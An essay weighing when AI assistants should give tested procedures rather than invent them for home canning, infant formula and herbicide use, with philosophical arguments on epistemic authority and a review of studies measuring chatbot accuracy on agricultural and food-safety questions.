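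Matching a homemade recipe to the nutrients on a formula label doesn't show that babies could grow on it. Some forms of a nutrient are hard for a baby to absorb, and nutrients such as calcium and phosphorus can interfere with each other. An assistant that wrote such a recipe would be synthesizing an untested procedure, as it would if it estimated a canning time from a list of ingredients.

In 2022, after an investigation of two infant *Cronobacter* cases, a manufacturer's recall led to a nationwide formula shortage, which gave parents a strong reason to look for substitutes. FDA allowed the import of some foreign brands under special rules and told parents to mix each imported powder according to its own label. Some of those brands are still sold in US stores, so the difference in scoop sizes still matters.

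FDA currently says most babies can switch brands, including to store brands, if the new formula is the same type, such as cow's milk-based or soy. It refers parents to a list of comparable products from a society of pediatric gastroenterologists and advises them to talk to the baby's doctor about any substitution. The academy says parents should not add extra water to make formula last longer, and both it and FDA advise against toddler formula for babies under 12 months.

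A cook can freeze an untested salsa, but a hungry baby can't wait, so an assistant that declines to give a homemade formula recipe needs to help the parent find formula. For US parents who can't afford it, the academy suggests food banks, the 2-1-1 helpline and WIC, a federal nutrition program that provides vouchers for formula.

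## The argument for deferring to tested procedures

An assistant could write instructions for an untested salsa or a homemade infant formula, but nobody would have measured whether they were safe. The case for giving a tested procedure instead has five premises:

1. Whether a procedure is safe depends on facts that someone has to measure.
2. The assistant has not measured them.
3. The user cannot detect an error in time to prevent the harm.
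4. The harm is grave, and a procedure made to order offers little extra benefit.
5. A tested procedure is available.

The assistant should give the tested procedure when all five conditions hold, as they do for a cook who wants to can pints of snap beans. Toepfer and colleagues measured how the beans heat, which the assistant has not done. Toxin in an underheated jar may leave no sign, and botulism can kill. A custom processing time would hardly improve the beans, and USDA publishes a time. Other cases are less clear.

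### Can calculation replace measurement?

Engineers can now calculate some of what testers used to measure. *CFD simulation and experimental validation of in‐container thermal processing in Fesenjan stew* (Soleymani Serami, Ramezan and Khashehchi, 2020) models an Iranian dish of meatballs and plums in a walnut and pomegranate sauce, sealed in a shallow aluminum container. The software divided the container into small cells and calculated how heat moved between them. Its predictions typically differed by 1.36°C from temperatures measured with probes in three real containers.

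The comparison also showed that the manufacturer was overheating the stew. Its center received a lethality of 17.68 minutes, while 6 to 7.65 minutes is usual for meat. The researchers estimated that the manufacturer could shorten the 42 minutes at full temperature by 11.5 minutes.

That stew's process had enough margin for a small error in the model, but a process that only just met its target would have none. With a z-value of 10°C, predicting a temperature 1.36°C too high overstates lethality by 37 percent, so the actual lethality would be 2.2 minutes when the calculated value is 3.

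The model also needed inputs that no recipe contains. The researchers measured the stew's composition and density and specified the size and position of every meatball and plum. They entered separate starting temperatures for the sauce (55°C), the meatballs (40°C) and the plums (25°C), along with the minute-by-minute temperature of the industrial pressure cooker. They also judged that the sauce was too thick to circulate. A cook who gives an assistant a recipe such as "six tomatoes, two onions, simmer until thick" has supplied almost none of this information.

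A simpler calculation by Etzel and colleagues shows how much one missing input can matter. If a food heats by conduction, the heating time *f*h is about 0.40 × r² ÷ α. Here r is the jar's radius, and α is the food's thermal diffusivity, a measure of how fast a change in temperature spreads through it. A pint jar has a radius of 4.1 centimeters, and most foods have a diffusivity between 1.0 and 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ square meters per second:

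**Slowest typical food: 0.40 × 0.041² ÷ (1.0 × 10⁻⁷) = 6,724 seconds, or 112 minutes**

**Fastest typical food: 0.40 × 0.041² ÷ (1.8 × 10⁻⁷) = 3,736 seconds, or 62 minutes**

Cranberries in syrup took only 27 minutes because the syrup circulated. The theory was much more accurate for cooling, predicting 290 minutes for the equivalent figure as the jars cooled on a bench, compared with a measured 270. Heating depends on the food, while cooling depends mostly on the air around the jar, which is much the same in every kitchen.

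A very capable model could do all of these calculations and choose a cautious value for every unknown, assuming that the food is low-acid, never circulates and has the lowest plausible diffusivity. Under Ball's formula, processing time rises in proportion to *f*h if nothing else changes, so a time based on 112 minutes would be about four times what the cranberries needed. The food would be overcooked but probably safe. This is a serious objection to premise 1, because a safe upper limit doesn't require exact measurements of the recipe.

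But the model would need a way to identify which values are cautious enough. In peas, lima beans and corn, spores survived treatments that should have been enough in theory, and Toepfer and colleagues learned this only by putting spores in jars. A model can use that finding for corn. For an unfamiliar mixture, its allowance for extra lethality would be a guess, and someone would still need to test the result.

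Premise 2 is true but less important than it seems. An assistant with access to Toepfer and colleagues' data can know how snap beans heat without having measured it. A cook with a calibrated pH meter and a temperature probe could also give the assistant new measurements, and the assistant would then be doing part of a process authority's job. Measurements from one batch would not be enough for a general recipe, since next year's tomatoes may be less acidic. The important question is therefore whether anyone has measured the food, and nobody has measured the family salsa.

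### Errors that users can notice

Premise 3 holds for botulinum toxin but not for every mistake in these fields. A farmer can catch some bad mixtures in a jar test or on a small plot. A parent can compare an assistant's scoop ratio with the one on the can before mixing the bottle. An assistant can therefore be freer in suggesting a mixing order that the farmer will test in a jar than in suggesting a canning time.

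People notice some mistakes only after the harm is done. A parent who makes formula slightly too weak may not realize it until the baby gains too little weight.

Users might also catch an error in the answer itself. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that AI errors are harder to catch than human experts' errors, because AI systems do not show hesitation, self-doubt or reasoning that people can follow. That description is too strong for current assistants, many of which write out their reasoning and can express doubt. A cook who read the reasoning might notice that the assistant had assumed pint jars when the cook was using quarts. But the cook still couldn't tell whether an estimated pH was right, however clearly the assistant explained it.

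Boiling low-acid home-canned food before eating it, as CDC advises, protects people even if they notice nothing wrong with it. An assistant should mention this step, but it is a poor reason to accept a doubtful canning time, because people may skip it, as the cook at the Ohio potluck did.

### How small the risk would have to be

Premise 4 compares a likely small benefit with an unlikely disaster. Synthesis is worthwhile only if:

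**Added probability of harm × cost of the harm < added benefit**

Suppose, for illustration, that canning the family salsa instead of *Choice Salsa* is worth $5 to the cook, and that a case of botulism costs $1 million in treatment, lost income and suffering. The family salsa would then be worth canning only if it added less than 5 in a million (5 ÷ 1,000,000) to the probability of botulism, compared with the tested procedure.

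The limit changes in proportion to the assumptions. The table gives the highest acceptable probability, in chances per million:

| Added benefit | Harm of $100,000 | Harm of $1 million | Harm of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| $5 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| $100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

A late grandmother's recipe could easily be worth $100 to someone, which raises the limit for a $1 million harm to 1 in 10,000. The benefit and the probability have to cover the same amount of food. If the $5 is for a batch of seven jars, the limit for each jar is about 0.7 in a million. Guests may eat the salsa too, so the cook's willingness to take the risk isn't enough to justify it.

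Counting safe jars could hardly establish a risk as low as 5 in a million. A tester who wanted 95 percent confidence that the risk was lower would need about 600,000 jars without a single poisoning, because at a risk of 5 in a million, that many jars would still have about a 5 percent chance of causing no harm. Even if all 2,034 of Toepfer and colleagues' pint jars had passed, they could have ruled out only risks above about 1,500 in a million.

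Laboratories avoid this problem by testing inoculated packs and by calculating from heating measurements. An assistant can use the published death rates of the spores, but it has no heating measurements for a new recipe, and the calculation requires both.

Badly canned food may rarely hurt anyone, though, so the risk could be below the limit even if nobody has proved it. Lúquez and colleagues' review found between five and six confirmed cases of botulism a year from home-canned food. Nobody knows how many jars Americans can each year or what share are canned unsafely. Suppose, for illustration, that the total is 10 million jars. The average risk would be about 0.55 cases per million jars, far below the limit of 5. But if unsafe procedures accounted for one jar in ten and for all of the cases, their risk would be 5.5 per million, just above the limit.

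By this calculation, an assistant would need to know the risk to within a few chances in a million to justify a $5 improvement, and it cannot know that for an untested recipe. Some synthesized procedures may still be worth the risk, but if a tested salsa would do almost as well, a cook who chooses it gives up at most $5 of value.

Premise 4 is weakest for foods that are reliably acidic. In Etzel and colleagues' applesauce, the heat treatment was equivalent to 250 minutes at 82.2°C (180°F). At that temperature, 0.0004 minutes kills 99.999 percent of *E. coli* O157:H7, so a cook who took the jars out a minute early would still have an enormous margin against that bacterium. But this is reassuring only if the food really is acidic, and canning guides once listed elderberries and white peaches as acid foods.

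### When no tested procedure is available

Premise 5 is false for white peaches and low-acid salsa, because nobody has published a tested canning time for them. The other four premises still count against inventing one, and the cook can freeze the food instead. For a parent who can't find formula, the case for declining to invent a procedure also depends on what the parent will do otherwise.

A tested procedure may also exist but not cover the user's situation, as when someone wants to can *Choice Salsa* in quart jars or follow a Georgia pesticide label in Alabama. When official procedures conflict, as they do on water temperature for infant formula, the assistant has to choose one and name its source.

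Deferring also requires the assistant to give the published procedure accurately, which is harder than deciding to give it. If the assistant tries to follow a tested recipe from memory but changes a tablespoon to a teaspoon, it has in effect written a new recipe.

### One error, many kitchens

One model answers questions from many people, so a single mistake can affect all of them. Suppose 1,000 cooks each work out their own canning time, and each has a 10 percent chance of choosing an unsafe one. On average, 100 cooks will have an unsafe time. If they all ask the same model instead, and it has a 10 percent chance of giving everyone the same unsafe time, the average is still 100, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 1,000 are at risk and a 90 percent chance that none are.

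A shared model makes a large cluster of poisonings possible, though it doesn't by itself increase the risk to each cook. It also makes second opinions less useful, because two neighbors who compare answers may both have asked the same model. Lange worries that AI's authority can reinforce itself in this way, as users lose the outside views that would reveal a mistake.

At the expected-harm calculation's break-even risk of 5 in a million, a million synthesized canning procedures would cause about five poisonings and produce $5 million in benefits, or $5 per cook. Many people would object to a product designed to make this trade.

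Institutions can also spread errors widely, as USDA did with the lemon juice in its blueberry pie filling. But everyone with the 2015 guide has the same page, so an independent website could find the mistake and report it. An assistant's answers are mostly private and can vary with the wording of the question, which makes a pattern of errors harder to notice. Once someone notices, the developer can correct the model for all users at once, while old canning books stay in people's kitchens uncorrected.

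### Replacing one's own judgment or weighing it

An assistant may find the right procedure while its own reasoning points to a different answer. People can face the same conflict with experts, and philosophers disagree about what they should do. Some think the expert's judgment should replace a person's own reasons, while others think it is strong evidence to weigh with everything else the person knows.

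The idea of replacement comes from political philosophy. In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz revised and defended his "service conception," in which an authority is justified by how well it serves the people under it. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out three conditions for this justification. People must act better on the reasons they already have when they follow the authority than when they judge for themselves. The authority must base its instructions on its own attempt to weigh those reasons. Getting the matter right must also be more important than deciding it for oneself.

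Canning times meet these conditions well. Cooks already want to avoid poisoning their guests, the testers work toward the same goal, and few people care about choosing the number of minutes themselves. An official ruling on how spicy salsa should be would fail the third condition. Raz holds that when the conditions are met, an instruction gives people both a reason to follow it and a reason not to act on their own contrary reasons.

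Raz also wrote that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, although Kirby finds other passages in Raz's work that suggest the opposite. Under this requirement, a cook who can't see the test data behind the *Ball Blue Book* has less reason to treat the company as an authority, even though its recipes may be as safe as those in the USDA guide.

Linda Zagzebski applied Raz's idea to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and is not simply added to them. People don't have to forget their own reasons. A driver at a red light may still be in a hurry, but the hurry doesn't count in deciding whether to stop.

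The main argument for deferring to tested procedures concerns track records. Suppose an institution gets 1 canning question in 1,000 wrong, and a cook gets 100 wrong. The cook follows the institution except in the 20 disagreements where the cook feels surest. The institution can be wrong in at most one of those 20, so the cook corrects at most one error and adds at least 19.

*Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) describes an experiment that Zagzebski uses to make the same point. A light is green 75 percent of the time and red the rest, and the task is to predict the next color. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75 percent of the time. Humans choose green only 75 percent of the time. If their guesses are unrelated to the actual sequence, they are right 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

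Lackey rejects the conclusion because a person could do just as well by giving the expert's view enough weight that it always outweighed their own reasons, without replacing those reasons. Better still, a person could follow the expert except when certain that the expert is wrong. In the canning example, this would help a cook who was reliably right when certain, but not the cook who was certain 20 times and wrong at least 19 of them. Whether an assistant should make such exceptions depends on how often it is right when it confidently disagrees with the guide.

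Lackey's other main objection concerns absurd advice. In an example from Zagzebski, a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey asks how the patient could recognize the advice as absurd without weighing it against other knowledge. She would treat experts as advisors, whose views we weigh with other evidence, as a jury does with expert testimony. Advisors should also explain their reasons, as extension services often do.

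Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends a narrower form of replacement. An expert has normally considered the evidence a layperson has, so a layperson who adds it to the expert's judgment counts it twice or weighs it badly. This argument doesn't apply if the layperson has evidence the expert lacks, if the expert is speaking outside their field, or if the same evidence reasonably supports more than one answer. Where it does apply, the layperson sets aside only reasons from within the expert's field, and can still rely on logic, other disciplines and the views of other experts.

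Grundmann holds that advice may be true even if it seems absurd. If someone lengthened a rope around the equator by 12 meters, it would lie 1.9 meters above the ground all the way around, which most people find hard to believe. Similarly, a jar of beans that has boiled for an hour may still contain live spores, even though it seems thoroughly cooked.

Other philosophers object to replacement because it seems to discard too much. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) finds it especially problematic when the person and the authority already agree. A food scientist who understands why salsa needs lemon juice would have to set that understanding aside and rely only on the guide. Leonard, a philosopher at the University of San Francisco, argues that the opinions of people still learning a field should also be given some weight. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) proposes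 treating an expert as an authority in some circumstances and as an advisor in others.

### When an official text seems mistaken

These views often lead to the same answer in practice. In USDA's blueberry pie filling recipe, the lemon juice listed for one quart doesn't match the amount for seven. On Raz's account, the assistant has a reason to question the one-quart figure, because a printing error doesn't result from anyone weighing the cook's interests. Grundmann would let the assistant compare the two columns, which takes arithmetic rather than food science, and check what other experts say. Lackey would also let it consider that this error is on the safe side. On any of these views, the assistant can point out the discrepancy and give the amount the national center confirmed.

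Grundmann's and Lackey's views also differ little in practice when there is new evidence. In the years between the elderberry measurements and the University of Georgia's correction, a well-informed assistant would have had evidence that the printed instructions didn't reflect. Grundmann's argument for replacement doesn't apply in that situation, and Lackey would weigh the new measurements heavily, so on either view the assistant should have warned cooks about the directions.

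Lange, who favors weighing, similarly concludes that people should normally defer to an AI system that has proved more reliable than they are. They should hold back if the question falls outside the area where the system has been validated, if the system shows bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable expert disagrees, or if they have evidence the system probably didn't consider. A cook whose assistant invents a canning time that conflicts with USDA's has at least one of these reasons to hold back.

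Grundmann's and Lackey's views differ when the assistant has only its own calculation and no new evidence. Suppose it calculates that quart jars of pork need 60 minutes at 240°F, not the 90 that Toepfer and colleagues recommended. Grundmann would disregard the calculation, because the testers knew the same physics and had better data. Lackey would count it as weak evidence, easily outweighed by the many jars that spoiled after being processed for 60 minutes.

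If the assistant instead calculated that the pork needed 120 minutes, Grundmann would still disregard the result unless it had independent support. On Lackey's view, even weak evidence of danger could justify a warning, since a false alarm would harm the cook much less than botulism would. The assistant could suggest freezing the pork or asking an extension office about the processing time. It would have no good reason to offer 120 minutes as a replacement, because nobody has tested that time either.

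## How accurately assistants give tested procedures now

No published study seems to have measured how often assistants give tested procedures correctly for home canning or infant formula. The closest tests cover farming and food businesses. In those tests, assistants did well on general crop questions but badly on herbicide labels.

### Three kinds of fault

An assistant can give a wrong number, such as 5 minutes of boiling for *Choice Salsa* instead of 15. It can leave out a condition, such as the need to boil for more than 15 minutes above 1,000 feet. It can also give a correct procedure for the wrong case, such as the *Choice Salsa* time for a family recipe.

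Adjesiwor (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Replace the Human Touch in Agricultural Extension?*, asked four chatbots how long to wait after applying the herbicide Zidua before planting grasses grown for seed. ChatGPT answered four months, Gemini at least 30 days, and Copilot two to four weeks. The correct wait is 11 months if the field has had more than 15 inches of rain and irrigation since the application, and 18 months if it has had less. Only Norm, a farming assistant from the company Farmers Business Network, answered correctly.

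A reviewer can catch a wrong number by comparing it with the source. The scoring scheme in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) compares the assistant's answer with a reference answer one fact at a time. If the reference answer gives 0.5 milliliters of an insecticide per liter of water and the assistant gives 5, that counts as a high-severity contradiction.

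A missing condition is harder to spot, because everything in the answer may be true. If an assistant said "11 months" and left out the rainfall condition, a farmer in a dry area could plant seven months too early. The reviewer would have to read the whole source to notice the omission.

An assistant's answer can match the source word for word and still be wrong for the user's situation, so a reviewer needs to know that situation too. For example, Adjesiwor asked for herbicides to control wild oats that had become resistant to the herbicide group ACCase inhibitors, and Copilot's list included three herbicides from that group.

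UC Rice Blog's *Be Wary of Relying on Chat GPT for Agricultural Questions* describes a similar mistake. The writer asked ChatGPT which insecticides were registered against armyworms in California's water-seeded rice, and it named six. Rice growers in the state used only one of them. The others were not used there, were not for armyworms or were no longer on the market. The undated post cites a 2023 study and probably concerns an early version of ChatGPT, so although it shows how assistants can fail, it can't be used to estimate how often they fail now.

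### The GROW weed test

*Battle of the Bots*, published by GROW, a US network of weed scientists, gives the most detailed results on herbicide labels. Extension scientists Bill Curran, Michael Flessner, Mark VanGessel and John Wallace put 24 questions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Google Gemini and ExtensionBot, which draws its answers from extension material. The questions covered herbicide use, herbicide resistance, weed biology and integrated weed management, which combines several methods of control. Some questions were simple, others had several steps, and a few contained misspellings or errors that a farmer might make.

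The scientists rated each answer excellent (3 points), good (2), fair (1) or poor (0).

| Chatbot | Overall score | Score on herbicide labels | Links to sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60% | 19% to 33% | Rarely |
| Gemini | 51% or 56% | 19% to 33% | About half the time |
| DeepSeek | 51% or 56% | 19% to 33% | Rarely |
| ExtensionBot | 54% | 43% | Consistently |

ChatGPT scored 60 percent, which GROW compares to a D-minus. A chatbot whose answers were all "good" would score only 67 percent, so ChatGPT's score does not mean that 40 percent of its answers were wrong.

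The differences between the chatbots are also small. GROW publishes only percentages, but the overall scores fit totals of 43, 40, 39 and 37 out of 72. With those totals, the lowest-scoring chatbot would have tied the highest if two of its answers had been excellent instead of poor. The label scores fit 4, 7 and 9 points out of 21, which would mean there were seven label questions. If so, ExtensionBot beat the best general chatbot on labels by two points, the difference between one fair answer and one excellent one.

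The low label scores are more informative than the ranking. Even ExtensionBot averaged only a little better than "fair". The chatbots' answers about labels were nearly always incomplete, though not necessarily wrong, and the chatbots misread long labels whose wording sometimes seemed to conflict.

For example, all four assistants correctly answered that a farmer can use the herbicide clethodim against grasses in alfalfa. But their answers left out important points, such as which grass species it does not control and the risk that another product in the tank will weaken it. None of the answers included advice to read the label, which is legally binding. DeepSeek's answer came closest to being good, but then digressed into how alfalfa can poison its own seedlings.

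Flessner suspected that old labels contributed to the errors. Many versions of a label circulate online, but the farmer has to follow the one on the jug.

Missing sources made other mistakes harder to catch. Wallace asked DeepSeek whether metribuzin would control pigweeds resistant to the herbicide atrazine. DeepSeek answered yes, on the mistaken grounds that metribuzin works in a different way. The two herbicides belong to the same group, and some weeds that resist one also resist the other. Gemini attributed one in ten herbicide failures to resistance, and Wallace could not tell where the figure came from.

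ExtensionBot's smaller collection of documents helped some of its answers and limited others. Its answer on killing weeds with flame was accurate but shallower than ChatGPT's. On how to tell whether a weed had survived because of herbicide resistance, it drew on a handful of factsheets and gave a short, very good answer, while the general chatbots added odd details. The Extension Foundation's *Independent evaluation*, a promotional page from ExtensionBot's developer, reports that ExtensionBot scored 80 percent on herbicide resistance, the highest of the four chatbots.

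The same page dates GROW's article to March 2026. GROW does not give the test date or the chatbot versions, so readers can't tell which models received these scores. It also doesn't report whether more than one scientist rated each answer, or whether the raters knew which chatbot had written it.

### Why another test found over 95 percent accuracy

A much larger test found far higher accuracy. The Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* (2026) announced AI AgriBench, a set of 416 farming questions with reference answers that the University of Illinois released in January 2026. According to AI AgriBench's *A domain-grounded benchmark for reliable agricultural question answering*, several systems scored above 95 percent for accuracy, and more than half scored above 90 percent. The models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, along with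 older ones such as GPT-4o. Scores were high on every topic, including weeds.

GPT-4o-mini, a language model, wrote the test questions from passages in extension publications and similar documents. Agronomists reviewed 951 questions and kept 416. The developers told the model to avoid references to particular regions, and this version of the test leaves out product choice and decisions that depend on a farm's own data. An assistant is most likely to give a correct procedure for the wrong case when the answer depends on the region, the product or the farm's data.

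The developers also removed every question whose answer wasn't in the source passage. The test therefore cannot show whether an assistant recognizes when no tested procedure exists, as it should when a cook asks about an untested salsa recipe. Some benchmarks do score refusals, including *KrishokChat* (2026), which tests farming advice in Bengali.

AI AgriBench's grading can miss a wrong number as well. Three AI models compare each answer with the reference and give it scores from 0 to 100. The developers acknowledge that the accuracy score does not always capture individual facts in a longer answer, so an answer that is sound except for a tenfold error in a dose might still score well.

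The completeness scores were also in the 90s, but the reference answers are only two to four paragraphs long. An assistant can include everything in such an answer and still omit many of the conditions on a long herbicide label, so the high scores don't necessarily contradict GROW's finding that chatbots leave things out.

The developers also checked whether models were repeating text from their training data. On 146 questions from documents published after September 2024, the models did about as well as on the full set, which suggests that they were applying general knowledge. General knowledge helps a model explain how soil acidity affects nutrients, but it is much less useful for a canning time, which an assistant has to remember exactly or look up.

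Letting a leading model search farming documents did not significantly improve its accuracy on these questions, perhaps because it already knew the material. GROW's label questions are closer to the task of repeating a tested procedure, but there were probably only seven of them, compared with 416 questions in AI AgriBench. Together, the two results suggest that an assistant can know a lot about a field and still be unreliable on the detailed instructions for a particular product.

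### Cucumbers and food-safety documents

*AI Tools Show Lacking When it comes to Agricultural Decision-Making* (2026), an article on Farms.com, describes a test by James Ladlee and Leah Fronk of Penn State Extension. They asked eight AI platforms ten questions about growing cucumbers, covering pests, diseases, pesticides, nutrients and general crop care, and compared the answers with extension publications and production manuals. Some answers were incomplete or too general, and some could mislead a grower in a particular region.

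Vegetable Growers News' *AI takes root* (2026) reports that the paid version of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok 3 generally did better than most of the free tools. But free Gemini ranked among the best, while the free versions of ChatGPT and Copilot ranked lower. Fronk and Ladlee concluded that none of the tools was reliable enough for choosing pesticides and application rates. They considered the tools more practical for general crop guidance and identifying diseases from photos.

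Neither article gives numerical scores, so readers can't tell how much better one tool did than another. Grok 3 came out in early 2025, so at least one of the models was about a year old when the articles appeared in April 2026. Early that year, Penn State Extension also launched its own assistant, which uses only vetted material. The gap between free and paid versions matters for canning too, since a cook with a quick question may well be using a free one.

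In *Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?*, Verburg-Hamlett (2024), a food-safety specialist at the University of Idaho, graded documents that ChatGPT wrote for food businesses. The documents were a hazard analysis for raw milk, a policy on good manufacturing practices and a procedure for cleaning a commercial mixer. Some were promising and others fell well short.

In a second bulletin, *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?* (February 2026), Verburg-Hamlett gave GPT-4o three prompts and scored each section of the resulting documents. A correct section earned 1 point, a potentially misleading one 0.5 and an incorrect one 0, though many sections received 0.75.

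| Document | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire for suppliers | 5.75 of 7 | 82.1% |
| Pest management program | 7.75 of 9 | 86.1% |
| Internal audit policy | 10.75 of 11 | 97.7% |

The bulletin prints the last total as "10.75 points out of 10", but the sections' maximum scores add up to 11, which fits the percentage.

GPT-4o's pest management program scored well overall but contained a serious mistake. It placed bait stations along the inside walls of the food plant as well as the outside ones. Verburg-Hamlett called the errors in this section critical, because bait stations belong only outdoors and indoor monitoring has to rely on live traps. The section lost half a point, the same as another section that named the pest-control company in the policy, a mistake that would only create extra paperwork whenever the company changed.

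GPT-4o also gave overly cautious advice. It banned all pesticide applications during production, although plants that run around the clock often use residual sprays on doorways and walls. This ban would be inconvenient to follow, but the rule on bait could put poison near food, and the scoring scheme does not measure danger separately.

These results are only indirect evidence about tested procedures. A supplier questionnaire has no single correct text, so writing one requires synthesis. One specialist graded one response to each prompt, and GPT-4o was almost two years old when the second bulletin came out.

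### Canning and infant formula

The existing food-safety and infant-feeding tests measure things other than how accurately assistants give tested procedures. *Cooking Up Risks* (2026) mainly tests whether a model will help someone do harm, not whether it gives correct canning times. It uses 2,124 malicious questions about food, along with reworded versions meant to get around a model's safeguards, and 1,000 harmless questions.

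In *Benchmarking AI Chatbots for Maternal Lactation Support*, Özer Aslan and Aslan (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 20 questions about breast-milk supply. The scores therefore don't show whether a chatbot would give the right scoop ratio or water temperature for formula.

The herbicide scores do not transfer to canning either. Canning might be easier for an assistant, because a recipe is much shorter than a label and one national guide covers most of the United States. But a model may have learned from recipes that break the USDA guidelines, like most of the salsa recipes from blogs that Savoie and Perry rated.

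Researchers could easily adapt the study by asking several assistants for salsa recipes and having raters check them against the guidelines in the same way. They could also ask about family recipes with no tested time, to see whether the assistants invent one. For formula, they could name a brand and bottle size and compare the answer with the label.

### How much a small test can show

Even a perfect score on a small test would leave room for many dangerous errors. The calculation works as it does for counting safe jars. An error rate *p* remains plausible if (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of answering *n* questions without such an error, is at least 5 percent:

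| Questions, all answered safely | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10, as in the Penn State test | 26% |
| 24, as in the GROW test | 12% |
| 416, as in AI AgriBench | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of what people ask, but specialists usually write or select them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Asking each question only once also fails to show whether an assistant answers consistently. Curran noticed that the chatbots often gave different answers the second or third time, and that ChatGPT sometimes gave a couple of wrong answers before an accurate one. An assistant that scores 90 percent when asked each question once might always get the same tenth of the questions wrong, or it might have a one-in-ten chance of getting any given question wrong. Extension staff could find consistent errors and warn people about them,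 but if the errors are random, any cook could get a wrong answer about any recipe.

For a 2024 article in Animal Frontiers, Jacquelyn Prestegaard-Wilson and Jeffrey Vitale asked three OpenAI models whether 5 acres was enough for a cow and calf. They asked each model 1,000 times for a dry county in Texas and a wetter one in Florida, where the correct answers differ. The Extension Foundation reports that accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 99.8 percent, depending on the model.

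A model that is right 0.2 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question gives the same wrong answer about 998 times in 1,000, so a rancher who asked again to check would almost always have got it again. This is a different problem from the one in the foundation's headline, which is that ChatGPT gave 1,000 different answers.

GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o gave nearly opposite answers, so a rancher could have received the opposite advice after OpenAI changed the model. That was one question, and both models are now old. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a score for one version is weak evidence about the next, so someone has to repeat the test after each major release. AI AgriBench has a fixed set of questions that can be reused for this. No comparable set seems to exist for canning or formula.

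## What strict deference costs

Strict deference would do some harm even if an assistant repeated every tested procedure perfectly. The assistant would tell some cooks to throw away safe food. It would leave others with no procedure at all, and they might get one from a less reliable source.

### Safe food thrown away

Casulli's example shows how rounding can lead people to throw away safe food. A laboratory calculates that the jars need 17 minutes 38 seconds, and the recipe rounds this up to 20 minutes. A cook who stopped at 18 minutes calls an extension agent. The jars had 22 seconds more than they needed, but most home canning recipes come without the data behind them, so the agent knows only the 20-minute figure and has to advise throwing the jars away.

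The agent is right to be cautious, because recipes with the same published time can have very different margins. If a laboratory always rounds up to the next five minutes, a published time of 20 minutes could come from any calculated time from just over 15 minutes to exactly 20. If those times were equally likely, 18 minutes would be long enough for three recipes in five. The agent would discard all five batches to avoid two that were at most two minutes short.

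If institutions published the calculated minimum beside the recommended time, the agent could save the other three. But some cooks would then process for only 17 minutes 38 seconds, losing the margin that now covers an inaccurate clock or a distraction. An assistant with the data could reduce this risk by using the minimum only to judge jars that had already been processed, and still recommending 20 minutes to anyone who hadn't started.

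The agent also needs to know what the cook did. "About 18 minutes" from memory is not precise enough when there are only 22 seconds to spare. Casulli notes that food companies record the formulation, times and temperatures of every batch, while no federal rule requires home canners to keep records. A cook who uses an assistant while canning could have it keep the log.

### Foods and kitchens with no tested procedure

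Anding and Fry's *Assessing Master Gardener Practices and Confidence in Responding to Clientele Questions* cites a 270 percent rise in requests to the national center for tested recipes between March 2020 and 2022. Testing cannot grow that fast. The center's first decade of grants produced 30-odd new canning recommendations, about three a year.

Cooks who use only tested recipes have gone without home-canned nopales, the prickly pear cactus pads common in Mexican cooking. Root Simple's *Four Ways to Preserve Prickly Pear Pads Nopales* (2012) reports finding no tested recipe for pressure-canning them, suggests that cuts to extension funding made the gap hard to close, and describes canning some anyway. For pickled nopales it borrows the national center's okra recipe, which is synthesis because the center tested that recipe with a different vegetable.

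In June 2024, home-canned nopales caused one of the largest botulism outbreaks on record in California. *Foodborne Botulism Outbreak After Consumption of Home-Canned Cactus (Nopales)*, by Vohra, Barash and colleagues, describes two family gatherings in Fresno County with 31 guests. All eight people who ate a nopales salad got botulism. Two needed ventilators, and one patient spent 42 days in the hospital, but all recovered. The woman who made the salad had dipped empty jars in boiling water, filled them with raw nopales and a little salt, and kept them in a shed for six weeks. She had preserved food this way for years. Investigators tested another of her jars of nopales and found no toxin.

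Friends and relatives had taught her the method, and she didn't know it was dangerous. Nobody had refused to help her, but an assistant that told her only that it had no tested procedure for nopales might have left her using the same method. She needed to hear why raw vegetables in a sealed jar are dangerous, and that she could freeze them instead. Vohra and colleagues call for canning guidance that suits people's languages and cultures. An assistant can help with language even under strict deference, because a faithful translation of a tested procedure keeps the same quantities and times.

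The safe ways to can New Mexico's red chile sauce have hurt its taste. *Preserving Red Chile*, a New Mexico State University class by Benson and Garica-Anaya, puts ripe red chile at about pH 4.6, on the boundary between acid and low-acid foods. Adding enough acid to reach pH 4.0, so that the jars could be boiled, made the sauce bitter and changed its color. Pressure-canning it for 26 minutes at 15 pounds overcooked it and made it separate. Focus groups disliked the results. The university still hopes to develop a recipe that is both safe and good, and an assistant that reasoned freely would face the same problem.

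Gaps in the tested recipes also affect people with particular diets. Most bottled lemon juice from concentrate contains sulfites, preservatives that some people have to avoid. The National Center for Home Food Preservation lets them use citric acid in plain canned tomatoes, but not in a salsa whose tested recipe calls for lemon juice. Others want less salt or sugar than the tested recipes contain. Healthy Canning's *The new home canners* describes some of them giving up canning and others looking for an untested recipe, though its evidence is anecdotal.

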